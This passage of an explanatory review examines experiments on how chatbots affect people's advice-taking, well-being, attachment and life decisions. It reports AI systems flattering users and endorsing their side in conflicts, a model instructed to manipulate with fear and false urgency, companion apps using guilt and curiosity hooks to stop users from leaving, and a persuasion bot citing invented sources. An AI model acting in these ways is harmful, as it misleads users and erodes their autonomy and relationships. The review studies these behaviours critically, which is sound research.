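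A better design would randomly choose which people with the same problem hear a particular recommendation. For example, a chatbot could advise half of a group of poor sleepers to give up evening coffee and talk to the other half about something else. The researchers would then ask everyone about coffee, and preferably about several things the chatbot never mentioned, to see how much people exaggerate.

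### What people were advised to do

Luettgau and colleagues don't publish examples of the advice participants received or count how much of it concerned a life decision. Their supplement contains the instructions they gave GPT-4o. The version for actionable advice told the model to suggest things like activities, new habits, contacting other people or professionals, and avoiding unhelpful behaviour, such as drinking coffee shortly before bed. It discouraged vague opinions like "try to work less". A model that follows these instructions will mostly suggest small, practical tasks. The researchers say that most participants asked about relatively low-stakes issues.

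This suggests that the 75.6% is mostly small changes. It belongs on the "followed advice" rung of the ladder, probably at the low end of that rung.

Luettgau and colleagues checked whether people were less likely to follow advice when more was at stake. They had GPT-4o pick out the most important advice in each conversation and grade how consequential it was, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take to carry out, then combined the three grades into a single score. Whether people followed the advice did not clearly depend on this score, and more than 60% reported following advice with high or very high stakes. The researchers conclude that people don't rely on a chatbot less when the consequences are greater, so developers should build in protections instead of trusting users to be careful.

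That conclusion seems too strong. The score isn't a measure of life decisions, because advice can gain points just by taking more than eight hours to carry out. The grading instructions also describe changing jobs and ending a relationship as "moderately reversible", so neither would reach the top of the reversibility scale. Advice with very high stakes must have been rare, since the researchers left seven people who received it off a chart because their groups were too small. The best estimate was that people followed high-stakes advice slightly less often, with a plausible range from a modest decline to practically no change, so they may have been somewhat cautious about it.

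People can also follow advice about a serious matter without taking a serious step. If a chatbot tells a woman to list the pros and cons of leaving her husband, a grader may reasonably classify this as advice about divorce, but she can follow it in ten minutes and stay married.

Luettgau and colleagues also measured the severity of participants' problems, as distinct from the stakes of the advice, by combining participants' own ratings with GPT-4o's. People with moderately severe problems were the most likely to follow the advice. Among those who rated their own problem as very severe, 62% followed it. Luettgau and colleagues call this remarkable because it is still a majority, but it is also 14 percentage points below the average for personal advice and barely above the rate for people who had chatted about their hobbies.

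People followed advice about health more often (73.0%) than advice about careers (64.8%), with advice about relationships in between (70.5%). All three rates are lower than the overall rate of 75.6%, so the researchers presumably calculated them on a different base, and the rates are more useful for comparing subjects than as absolute figures. Career advice may take longer to follow, because other people have to answer emails and offer interviews.

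Short follow-ups are a problem for studies of life decisions in general. Two to three weeks is long enough to start exercising, but someone who decided in early July to retrain as a nurse would have had little to report by the end of the month. A longer follow-up, such as Levitt's six months, could have revealed bigger decisions or shown that most of the new habits had lapsed.

### Feeling better than whom?

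Luettgau and colleagues also measured whether the conversations helped people, using a single well-being score that combined ten questionnaires. They measured it before the conversation, right after it and at the follow-up. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored slightly lower than the hobby group, by 0.09, relative to where each group had started. By the follow-up, the difference had shrunk to 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero.

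The abstract says that personal advice temporarily reduced well-being, while the discussion says that the conversations temporarily boosted it, and later explains that the boost came from talking about hobbies. The 0.09 is a gap between two groups, so it doesn't show that personal advice lowered well-being. The gap would be the same if hobby chats raised the score by 0.12 and personal conversations raised it by 0.03, or if hobby chats raised it by 0.05 and personal conversations lowered it by 0.04. It is safer to say that talking about a problem left people feeling slightly worse than talking about a hobby did, and that the difference was gone within weeks.

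This isn't very surprising, since talking with anyone for twenty minutes about a difficult marriage will usually be less cheerful than talking about gardening. The lack of any later benefit weakens the case for AI advice more, because people accept an unpleasant conversation in the hope that something will improve.

People who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't, but the difference was at least as large in the hobby group, where the advice had nothing to do with the participants' problems. The most likely explanation is that people who are ready to make changes both follow suggestions and feel better over the next few weeks. Some participants may also have said that they followed the advice and felt better because they thought the researchers wanted to hear it.

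Averages could hide serious harm to a few people, so the researchers also counted how many moved into the clinical range for depression or anxiety. About 6% to 8% did in each condition, and similar proportions got noticeably worse, with no detectable difference between the personal advice and hobby groups. These changes therefore look like the ordinary ups and downs of a large sample, although without a control group it would have seemed alarming that more than a hundred people became clinically anxious or depressed after confiding in a chatbot. The trial was still far too small to detect rare, severe harm, and it didn't test people in crisis or months of heavy use.

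### Background information and flattery

Of the three settings, only personalisation changed how often people said they followed the advice. When GPT-4o had participants' background files, 77.7% said they followed its advice, compared with 73.6% when it didn't. The researchers assigned this at random, so the file probably caused the 4-point difference, although the effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 8 points. At the follow-up, participants in the personalised version had slightly higher well-being than those in the non-personalised version, but no higher than the hobby group.

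The comparison was narrow because, even without the file, GPT-4o had the question the participant had chosen to discuss and their answer to it, and could gather more information over 20 minutes. The file added details such as the person's age and their other questionnaire answers. The models in the political experiments had similarly little information. Luettgau and colleagues think their 4 points may be a lower bound, because a commercial chatbot can remember dozens or hundreds of conversations. This is plausible, but most of the benefit may instead come from the first few relevant facts, and an experiment that compares one small file with none can't show which is true.

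Religious believers, younger people and experienced chatbot users were more likely to follow the advice, as were people who found it surprising. That last correlation is weak evidence against the idea that chatbots only tell users what they already planned to do. Because participants shaped their own conversations, none of these correlations show what caused people to follow the advice.

An AI grader scored GPT-4o's replies for sycophancy, and the overall score had no detectable relationship with whether participants followed the advice. Two of its five components, flattery and seeking the user's approval, were associated with following more advice. But the researchers analyzed the components after seeing the main result, and testing five of them makes a chance finding more likely. Friendly, motivated participants might also both attract compliments and carry out suggestions. Testing whether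 sycophancy makes people follow advice would require an experiment that varies it deliberately.

### Advice that takes the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied how AI models respond to conflicts between people. Science published a version in March 2026, according to HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026). In the October 2025 preprint, the team first measured how often 11 AI models side with the user. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts where the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong. On average, the models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of these cases. The models were given only one side of each story, but so were the forum's readers, so this can't explain the disagreement.

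Cheng and colleagues then ran two preregistered experiments. In one, 804 people read about an imaginary conflict and saw an AI response that either affirmed the user's behaviour or called it wrong. In the other, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI for eight rounds. The researchers randomly gave each person either a sycophantic AI, which endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial chatbots do, or one that was much less likely to agree. Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising or changing their behaviour.

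In the live conversations, people who talked to the sycophantic AI rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a 7-point scale, and 0.49 points less willing to make amends. The differences were larger with the imaginary conflicts, at 2.04 and 1.45 points. People are presumably easier to sway about a stranger's quarrel than about their own, so there is good reason to expect effects found in role-play to be smaller in real life.

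A reduction of 0.49 points, or about 10%, is modest. The average participant with the sycophantic AI still rated their willingness at around 4.4 out of 7, slightly above the middle of the scale. But the conversation was short, and the effect came from changing only how much the AI agreed with the user.

We also can't tell from the experiments which AI moved people. No group discussed something unrelated or skipped the conversation, so the sycophantic AI may have talked people out of apologising, or the critical one may have talked them into it. The paper's title assumes the former. In the experiment with imaginary conflicts, the critical response stated outright that people were in the wrong, which could easily explain a fair part of the difference. This uncertainty matters less to users than to psychologists. Commercial chatbots resemble the sycophantic version, so the experiment still suggests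 that people would be more willing to make up if chatbots were more critical.

Willingness to apologise is only a stated intention, and the conflicts were in the past, so some participants may have had nothing left to repair. The researchers asked for fairly low-stakes, ambiguous conflicts to avoid distressing people. A person who feels more in the right after every argument, and apologises less, could plausibly leave a relationship that would otherwise have lasted, but that would take many conversations over months, and the experiment covered only one.

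Cheng and colleagues searched the transcripts for an explanation and found that the sycophantic AI mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. The analysis was exploratory, but it points to an influence that users would find hard to notice. A chatbot can discuss the user's feelings accurately and at length without ever asking how the other person saw the situation.

Participants also rated the sycophantic AI's responses about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. This is a serious problem for any company that improves its chatbot by asking users which answers they prefer, because it will tend to select the answers that make people less willing to apologise.

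In the debating experiments, someone chose the AI's position in advance. A sycophantic chatbot instead pushes users further in the direction they are already leaning, so its advice on whether Katie Moran should leave her boyfriend would depend on which way she was leaning. Across many users, this could lead to both more break-ups and more reconciliations, and a study that measured only the average number of break-ups might find no effect.

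### Pretend decisions

Researchers can study bigger decisions if participants only pretend to make them. In the University of British Columbia (UBC) interview *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025), UBC computer scientist Vered Shwartz describes one such experiment. Thirty-three people pretended to be considering whether to become vegan, buy an electric car or go to graduate school. Before and after chatting with either a human persuader or GPT-4, they rated how likely they were to make the change. GPT-4 was more persuasive on all three topics, especially veganism and graduate school.

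This is weak evidence about life decisions. Someone who pretends to consider graduate school has no fees to pay and no job to give up, so she risks nothing by becoming enthusiastic. Thirty-three people is also a very small sample for three topics and two kinds of persuader. If each person had one conversation, each combination would have only five or six people, and a single impressionable participant could change the result. The AI was told not to reveal what it was, but almost everyone worked it out, and some may have given it the ratings they thought an impressive machine deserved.

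In the transcripts, GPT-4 wrote eight sentences for every two from a human, which fits the finding that AI persuades by supplying more material. Much of this material was practical, such as the names of vegan brands or of universities to apply to, and Shwartz considers this one of the main reasons for its success. Practical help could matter more in real life than in a role-play, because people often do nothing when they don't know where to start. However, the human persuaders were better at asking questions to learn about the other person. A good adviser would need to ask such questions first for a decision like graduate school, where the right answer depends on the person's finances, abilities and family.

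### Invented funds and supplements

Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, used much larger samples and gave participants small sums of real money to keep or give up. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. About a third took part in experiments on public policy, and the rest made choices about money or health.

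In the finance experiments, participants believed they were testing an investment platform. They divided an imaginary sum, £1,000 in the UK, between a steady fund and a riskier one, both invented by the researchers. In the health experiments, they compared two invented supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation, one of which worked better but had worse or less certain side effects. They then talked to Gemini for at least five rounds and chose again.

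Gemini always had a hidden goal of steering the participant towards one of the options. One version was told to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. The other was not told to manipulate, and was instructed not to invent information or deceive anyone. A third group turned over cards with one-sided arguments for the same options instead of talking to an AI. The experiment therefore measures how much a conversation adds beyond biased reading material, which is a tougher comparison than a chat about hobbies.

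The percentages in this table are calculated from the counts that Akbulut and colleagues published. The switching rows cover people who initially preferred the option that was not promoted. The rows on firmer preferences cover people who were neutral or already leaned towards the promoted option, and show the share who moved at least half the remaining distance towards it.

| Outcome | Cards | AI told not to deceive | AI told to manipulate |
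|---|---|---|---|
| Finance: switched to the promoted fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: preference became much firmer | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: asked to speak to an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: staked some of a small bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: switched to the promoted supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: preference became much firmer | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: asked to speak to an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
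| Health: gave up some of a bonus for a trial pack | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Gemini had a large effect on imaginary investments. It persuaded nearly two thirds of the people who had preferred the other fund to switch, compared with about a third for the cards. The effect was much smaller when participants could lose real money. The share who staked their bonus was only 10 points higher after talking to the manipulative AI than after reading the cards, even though the bonus was just £1 in the UK and the gamble was attractive, since it could double the money and would at worst halve it. In the health experiments, the AI's 9-point lead in switching fell to about 1 point when people had to give up money, a difference that could easily be chance.

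The pattern is consistent with opinions being easier to change than behaviour, but the measures differ too much to prove that AI influence fades as people have more to lose by acting. People staked their bonus on whatever mix of funds they had ended up with, including a mix that Gemini had argued against. Their bets may therefore reflect confidence in their own plan, or a taste for gambling, more than obedience to the AI.

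Akbulut and colleagues describe manipulation as highly effective in finance and least effective in health. But among people who already leaned towards the promoted option, the manipulative AI strengthened the preference of a larger share in health (59%) than in finance (49%). Its lead in health looks small because the cards did nearly as well there. The cards were much more persuasive about supplements than about funds, perhaps because they took the form of customer reviews. The researchers acknowledge that differences between the cards could partly explain the result.

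Participants also found Gemini more repetitive and less knowledgeable about supplements than about investments. The researchers suspect that its built-in caution about health made it stick to the information in its instructions. There may also be a simpler reason. If AI persuades mainly by supplying facts, it will struggle with a supplement that doesn't exist, because the only facts available are the few the researchers made up. With an invented fund, it can still explain inflation and diversification. The health result is therefore weak evidence about real treatments, where a model can draw on the medical literature.

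More manipulation did not reliably bring more success. In the policy conversations, where the researchers counted manipulative techniques, these appeared in 30.3% of replies from the AI version instructed to use them and 8.8% of replies from the other version. In finance, the manipulative version was better at strengthening people's existing preferences but not clearly better at getting them to switch.

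Health was the exception. The manipulative AI got 55% of people to switch, while the AI told not to deceive got 41%, no better than the cards. Fear and guilt may be especially effective when people think about their bodies. But the less manipulative AI was also told not to make things up, which could have been the bigger handicap in a conversation about a fictional product. The researchers didn't count techniques in the health conversations, so we don't know which explanation is right.

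In the policy conversations, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's beliefs. Such appeals may backfire, or the model may have resorted to them when participants were already resisting. Individual techniques were not assigned at random, so the correlation is consistent with both explanations.

Participants in India responded differently from those in the UK and the US on most measures. For instance, they were more likely to commit to the supplement, even though their preferences strengthened less. This is another reason to be careful about generalizing from Luettgau's trial, which covered only the UK.

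These choices differed from life decisions mainly because participants had no history with the options. No one had held a view on the funds or supplements for more than a few minutes, or could ask a friend who had tried them. Akbulut and colleagues list mental health, companionship and romance among the subjects that still need testing. People bring strong feelings and long histories to conversations about these subjects, and the researchers could not replace those with an invented product.

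## Experiments on emotion and attachment

Researchers who study emotion usually let participants talk to a chatbot about their own lives, often for weeks. Participants may feel better when a conversation ends (mood), be less lonely or depressed weeks later (well-being), or miss the chatbot when it is gone (attachment). These outcomes are easy to confuse, but each can change without the others. None of these trials tracked whether participants left a job or a partner, so effects on life decisions can still only be inferred from changes in feelings.

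### A month of warm conversation

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial that best separates the three outcomes. The team, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They controlled its warmth with a steering vector, a pattern that researchers add to a language model's internal activity while it writes. High settings made the model joke, claim feelings and experiences of its own, and express interest in the user, while low settings made it formal and distant. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five settings and to conversations about either personal matters or British politics.

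People felt about 2.5 points better after talking to a warm version than after talking to a cold one, but this gain shrank over the month. Well-being did not improve, and after four weeks the researchers detected no difference between the warm and cold groups in loneliness, anxiety or depression. Participants who had discussed personal matters had slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much people normally differ from one another. An effect of 0.2 SD is conventionally considered small, so this one is tiny. It is consistent with the advice trial by Luettgau and colleagues, where talking about a personal problem left people no better off weeks later than talking about a hobby.

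The results for attachment were different. The warm versions made people sadder when conversations ended (by 6 points out of 100) and more interested in future AI companionship (also by 6 points), while a single conversation had no detectable effect on that interest a month later. Participants at first found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but the difference had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session. Kirk and colleagues describe this pattern as "wanting" separating from "liking", which is familiar from addiction research. They count 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because their sadness at parting rose while their liking fell. That share was about 4 percentage points higher with the warm versions than with the cold ones. However, the classification is based on the direction of two questionnaire trends, which is far short of a diagnosis,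 and much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose the AI.

Kirk and colleagues' measure of reliance is the most relevant to life decisions. It covers wanting to discuss problems with the AI, acting on its advice and using its information. Warmth raised reliance by only 2.7 points. Talking about personal matters instead of politics raised it by 8.6, and the gap grew from about 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. Part of the gap comes from the choice of topics, because a chat about tax policy gives people little advice to act on. But this is some of the only experimental evidence on how daily conversation affects an AI's influence. People who discussed personal matters came to rely on the AI more, relative to the politics group, while enjoying it less, and they did not start to discount what it told them.

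Appeal and attachment both peaked at a warmth setting of 0.5, half the maximum, and people found the warmest version off-putting. On the same scale, the median AI model released in 2025 was at about 0.3, not far below the peak. A company that adjusts its chatbot to please users in short tests could easily end up, without intending to, at the setting that produces the most attachment.

### Five minutes a day with ChatGPT

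OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a similar four-week trial on ChatGPT itself, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 people to use it for at least five minutes a day, and randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but also socialising slightly less. Because every group used a chatbot, the season or something else that month could have caused these changes.

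The finding that heavier users ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable has a different weakness, because nobody was assigned to heavy use. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely participants were at the start, but that doesn't account for changes during the study. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week, for example, may become lonelier and also have more free evenings to talk to ChatGPT.

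Even the randomised comparison is hard to interpret. At equal levels of use, people with a voice version were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. But the voices also increased use, to as much as 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice, compared with 4.4 for text. If longer use is harmful, comparing people at equal levels of use leaves out the harm the voices caused by increasing use.

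Dependence was low after the first week, at 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. This is unsurprising given about five minutes of use a day, and we can infer little from it about people who confide in a chatbot for hours.

### Chatbots built to help

Better evidence of lasting improvement comes from a chatbot that clinical researchers designed for treatment. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) tested Therabot, developed at Dartmouth College, on 210 adults who had depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. About half got access to Therabot, and the rest were put on a waiting list. Those with access used it for about six hours over four weeks, and their symptoms fell more than those of the waiting-list group at both four and eight weeks.

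Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) gives the average reductions among users as 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for concerns related to eating disorders. These figures compare users' symptoms before and after using the app, so they include any recovery that would have happened without it. Comparing users with people on a waiting list also can't show whether Therabot's therapeutic method mattered, or whether any friendly daily conversation would have helped. Still, that comparison is realistic for many patients. Nicholas Jacobson, who helped lead the work, says in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) that the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety alone for every available provider.

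Participants rated their bond with Therabot about as highly as outpatients rate their bond with a therapist. So attachment is not harmful in itself, and it may be part of how the treatment works. But staff supervised the participants' use of Therabot. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected Therabot's inappropriate responses 13 times.

Older therapy chatbots had milder effects. A review of 14 studies, *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, found consistent short-term reductions in depression and mixed results for anxiety. In one of these trials, depression fell by about 0.44 standard deviations more among students who used the chatbot Woebot for two weeks than among students who only received information.

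In *Structured AI Dialogues Can Increase Happiness and Meaning in Life*, Schöne, Salecha and colleagues tested a much shorter intervention on 2,922 people who were not selected as patients. One chatbot helped users thank a friend or relative, another helped them relive a good experience, a third asked what gave their life meaning, and a fourth had them retell their life as a hero's journey. All four improved mood, life satisfaction and sense of meaning compared with a control chatbot. The researchers claim only short-term gains, and people who have just talked about the best parts of their lives will probably rate their lives more highly for a while, whether or not anything has changed.

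The chatbots also made people more interested in seeing a human therapist, including some who had previously been unwilling. This is only a stated intention, but it is the result in this group closest to a consequential choice. Seeing a therapist would also give users another adviser besides the chatbot. Schöne and colleagues warn that their findings don't extend to AI emotional support in general.

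### Keeping users from leaving

Companion apps, which offer an artificial friend or partner, make money from advertising and subscriptions, so their makers have a reason to keep people talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four messages with a companion and then announcing that it was leaving, 200 times per app. PolyBuzz responded manipulatively 59% of the time, Talkie 57%, Replika 31%, Character.ai 26.5% and Chai 13.5%. Some of these replies appealed to guilt ("I exist solely for you"), some hinted at a secret or a selfie, and some described physically holding the user back. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, never responded manipulatively.

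The other five apps replied manipulatively to an average of 37% of farewells, but most conversations don't contain a farewell. De Freitas and colleagues checked three sets of real conversations and found that people said goodbye in 12% to 23% of them. If people said goodbye at the same rate on the companion apps, roughly 4% to 9% of conversations would include a manipulative reply. Heavy users would see more of these replies, because people say goodbye more often in long conversations.

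To test whether the replies work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk to a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie either wished them well or used one of five manipulative replies. After a polite goodbye, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.2 messages. When Jessie said there was one more thing to tell them, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. After the guilt-inducing reply, they stayed for 42 seconds. The paper's headline figure of "up to 14×" refers to the number of messages, and the most effective reply kept people 82 seconds longer than the polite goodbye.

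Curiosity kept people talking after the hint, and anger made them send more messages after each of the five replies. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the increase. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued. In 75% of them, people repeated that they wanted to leave, and many replied only to be polite.

A weakness of the experiment is that participants said goodbye because the website told them to. They may have had nowhere else to be, and a user who needs to collect a child from school is probably harder to delay. In a second experiment, the hint worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15, so it doesn't seem to need much rapport. Neither experiment tested a companion that someone had been talking to for a year, and guilt might work much better in that case.

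Another 1,137 people read one of the exchanges and said how they would react. Replies that used guilt or physical restraint made them more likely to say they would quit the app and warn others. The curiosity reply did not, although people recognised it as manipulative. A company that relied on complaints to find bad behaviour would therefore remove the guilt but keep the curiosity reply, which works best.

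### Two weeks without AI

If chatbots replace human contact, blocking access to them should increase it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, tested this on 625 American ChatGPT users. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services for either one day or two weeks. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely (by 0.10 SD) and met others in person more often (by 0.18 SD). The difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD two weeks after they regained access. Their mood and general well-being did not detectably change.

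Participants mostly used ChatGPT for work, and only about 3% of the conversations they shared were about relationships or personal reflection. So the likely explanation is that AI removes small reasons to talk to others. Some said that when they went without it, they asked a relative for a recipe or a colleague for ideas.

The effects are small and open to doubt. Participants knew how long they had gone without AI and reported their own loneliness, so expectations could account for some of the change. The two-week group could earn an $80 bonus and the one-day group less than $6, which may be why 86% of the two-week group finished and only 74% of the one-day group did. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they adjusted for dropout, but they could only adjust for differences they had measured.

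*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, then surveyed 439 of them again about 12 months later. At the second survey, people who used their companions more intensively spent less time with others in person and had lower well-being. The study didn't assign people to use a companion, and it measured use, social contact and well-being at the same time, so losing friends could just as well have led people to the app. It provides stronger evidence that companion use deepens over time, since those who used the app most intensively at the start later confided in it more and used it more for company.

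### Flattery and the next talk with a friend

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied how chatbots affect people's use of their other advisers. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no AI. Those with an AI discussed topics such as relationships and career decisions with it every other day for three weeks.

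People normally prefer to take personal problems to friends and family. This preference was 0.37 points weaker on a 7-point scale among people who used the sycophantic AI than among those who used the neutral one, and the sycophantic AI's users ended up nearly as inclined to ask the AI as to ask someone close to them. They also reported stronger intentions to act on its advice and slightly less satisfaction with their social lives (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70). They did not spend less time with other people. Zhao and colleagues did find a change in social contact, but they removed AI altogether, while this experiment varied only how much the AI agreed with users.

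People can see their friends as often as before but stop asking them for advice. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic AI made participants feel more strongly that they had already talked through their problem enough, and expect that a friend, partner or relative would take more effort to understand them. These effects were small (0.26 and 0.18 SD), but people who feel this way may never mention the problem to a friend who would have disagreed with them.

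The apology experiments by Cheng and colleagues left open whether the flattering AI or the critical one had influenced people. In an additional experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues with 1,099 people, a sycophantic AI did not make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral AI did. This suggests that the critical AI caused a good part of the difference Cheng and colleagues found. However, the two teams asked different questions, and feeling more in the right is not quite the same as blaming someone else.

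### Why the results differ

Experiments on whether AI companions relieve loneliness seem to conflict. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes experiments in which an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. But UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes an experiment in which 296 new students each texted a fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI or wrote one sentence in a journal every day for two weeks. Only those who texted a student became less lonely, by about 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. According to the review, the human pairs in one such experiment had an advantage because they had briefly met in person.

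Much of the disagreement comes from what each team compared AI with.

| Trial | Comparison | Mood | Later well-being | Attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues: warm AI | Cold AI | Better, but fading | No difference | Stronger |
| Ibrahim and colleagues: sycophantic AI | Neutral AI | Better | Less satisfied with social life | Felt more understood by the AI |
| Heinz and colleagues: Therabot | Waiting list | Not reported | Fewer symptoms | Bond similar to that with a therapist |
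| Schöne and colleagues: structured dialogue | Control chatbot | Better | Short-term gains only | Not reported |
| Zhao and colleagues: two weeks without AI | One day without AI | No difference | Less lonely | Reported using AI less afterwards |

Therabot's success doesn't contradict the students' disappointment, because a chatbot can be better than nothing and worse than a person. The type of user matters too, since people with clinical depression have more room to improve than a representative sample of British adults. Design probably also matters, because Therabot and the structured dialogues followed methods backed by psychological research, while general chatbots mostly follow the user's lead. But no trial in the table gave the same people both kinds of chatbot, so the evidence doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from design.

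Fang and colleagues found worse outcomes among people who used ChatGPT for longer each day. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, however, how much people benefited from stopping varied with how long they had had an account, not with their daily use. The length of the habit may matter more than the time spent each day, although people who signed up early could differ in other ways.

### From a feeling to a decision

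A temporary change in mood or opinion could change only a decision that the person can carry out right away. The effects on mood in these trials were also small, and emotional appeals had no clear advantage over other strategies in the petition experiments.

Lasting changes in well-being could matter more. A person who recovers from depression may no longer want to leave her job, or may now have the energy to leave, even if the chatbot never mentioned work. The evidence for lasting improvement comes mainly from chatbots built for therapy, and it doesn't show how recovery would affect any particular decision.

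Attachment is the most plausible way for ordinary chatbots to change people's life decisions. It doesn't favor any particular decision, but it could make people more likely to follow whatever the chatbot recommends. This could happen through trust. Fang and colleagues found that people who trusted ChatGPT more were also more dependent on it, but they measured both at the end, so they can't tell which came first. The finding that people had stronger intentions to act on a sycophantic AI's advice is better evidence, because the researchers assigned the AI at random.

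Extra time with a chatbot matters mainly because it can renew effects that would otherwise fade. An additional eighty-two seconds is too short to change a major decision, such as whether to end a marriage, on its own.

The loss of other advisers may be the most serious possibility, because it would remove a check on bad advice. It wouldn't have mattered much to Mike Brown, whose other advisers agreed with Pi, but it would matter to someone whose sister would have talked her out of resigning. So far the experiments show small shifts in whom people want to ask and how often they meet other people, but it is unknown whether these shifts change decisions. Researchers could test this by randomly giving people a warm or a cold chatbot for a month, having both chatbots make the same harmless recommendation, and counting how many people in each group follow it.

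## What users, app makers and chat records report

Chatbot trials have rarely lasted more than a month, and researchers have seldom checked whether participants went on to leave a partner or a job. Outside the trials, people talk to chatbots for months about real marriages and illnesses. Evidence about these conversations comes from app makers, analyses of chat records, and users or their families. These sources cover life decisions more directly than the trials do, but they have no control groups.

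### Twenty-four ratings

In *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*, Samin (2025) announced a chatbot that he and his collaborators had built to convince people that AI could kill everyone. He posted the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers already worry about this, and reported 24 user ratings, which averaged 4.46 with a median of 5.

The chatbot asks how helpful a message was, on a scale from "Not at all" to "Completely changed my mind". Samin and his commenters refer to scores of 0/10 and 10/10, so the scale apparently runs from 0 to 10 and the average is slightly below the middle. More importantly, the question is about helpfulness, while the top answer is about changing one's mind. The average therefore doesn't measure persuasion, because someone who already agreed with the chatbot can give either a zero or a high score. One person gave a zero because they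 were already convinced, and Samin was suspicious of some positive ratings from AI safety researchers, who presumably agreed with the chatbot before they tried it.

A commenter, OscarD, pointed out that even a rating of 10 doesn't mean someone has been persuaded or will act differently. Samin replied that the label on the scale and people's written comments made him optimistic. He was more concerned that the people who rate responses may not be typical of the chatbot's users.

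This self-selection happens more than once. Only some people click on an advertisement about AI killing everyone, some of those leave after reading the first long reply, and only a few of those who stay give a rating. In Samin's own data, ratings depended on the audience. The average fell after he posted on the forum, and people who arrived through advertisements he could track gave noticeably higher ratings on average, although their median was the same.

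Samin could run a much better test fairly cheaply. He could ask a few hundred people to list the most likely causes of human extinction, randomly give half of them his chatbot and the other half a chatbot about something else, then ask again. That would measure changes in opinion, but not in behavior.

On the forum, a commenter called titotal found that the chatbot had cited a survey figure and a passage that did not exist, with links that led nowhere, and called it a "lying propaganda bot". Samin replied that the website warns users about invented links, that the chatbot doesn't make up facts on purpose to help its case, and that most conversations are about arguments rather than surveys. This is a reasonable defence of his intentions, but a user who believes an invented figure has still been misled. High ratings wouldn't reveal the problem, because users can't mark a message down for an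 error they didn't notice.

Another commenter, Ian Turner, asked whether the same method could persuade people that vaccines are dangerous. Samin answered that the chatbot works because its arguments are valid. But he also keeps its instructions private because he worries that someone could change them to argue for anything, true or not. His worry seems closer to the truth than his answer, since inaccurate claims in the experiments with debaters were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones.

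### Apps that promise new habits

Thrive AI Health, a company announced in 2024, aims to change users' habits, which is closer to changing a life decision than changing an opinion about AI is. Such an app could also collect better evidence than Samin did, because a phone or watch can record sleep and steps without relying on what users say.

Even so, such records can make a useless app look effective. Suppose 1,000 people download a sleep app, 300 still use it after three months, and 240 of those 300 sleep better than when they started. The company can truthfully advertise that 80% of its active users sleep better, but those 240 people are only 24% of everyone who downloaded the app, and nobody knows how the 700 who stopped using it are sleeping.

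The app may not be why the 240 slept better, either. People tend to download a sleep app when they are sleeping unusually badly, and a bad month is often followed by a better one. They may also have just decided to change, and so would have made some progress with a paper diary. The easiest way to find out is to make a random half of new users wait, as the Therabot researchers did. A company can easily do this when it has more applicants than places.

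### A week of conversations with Claude

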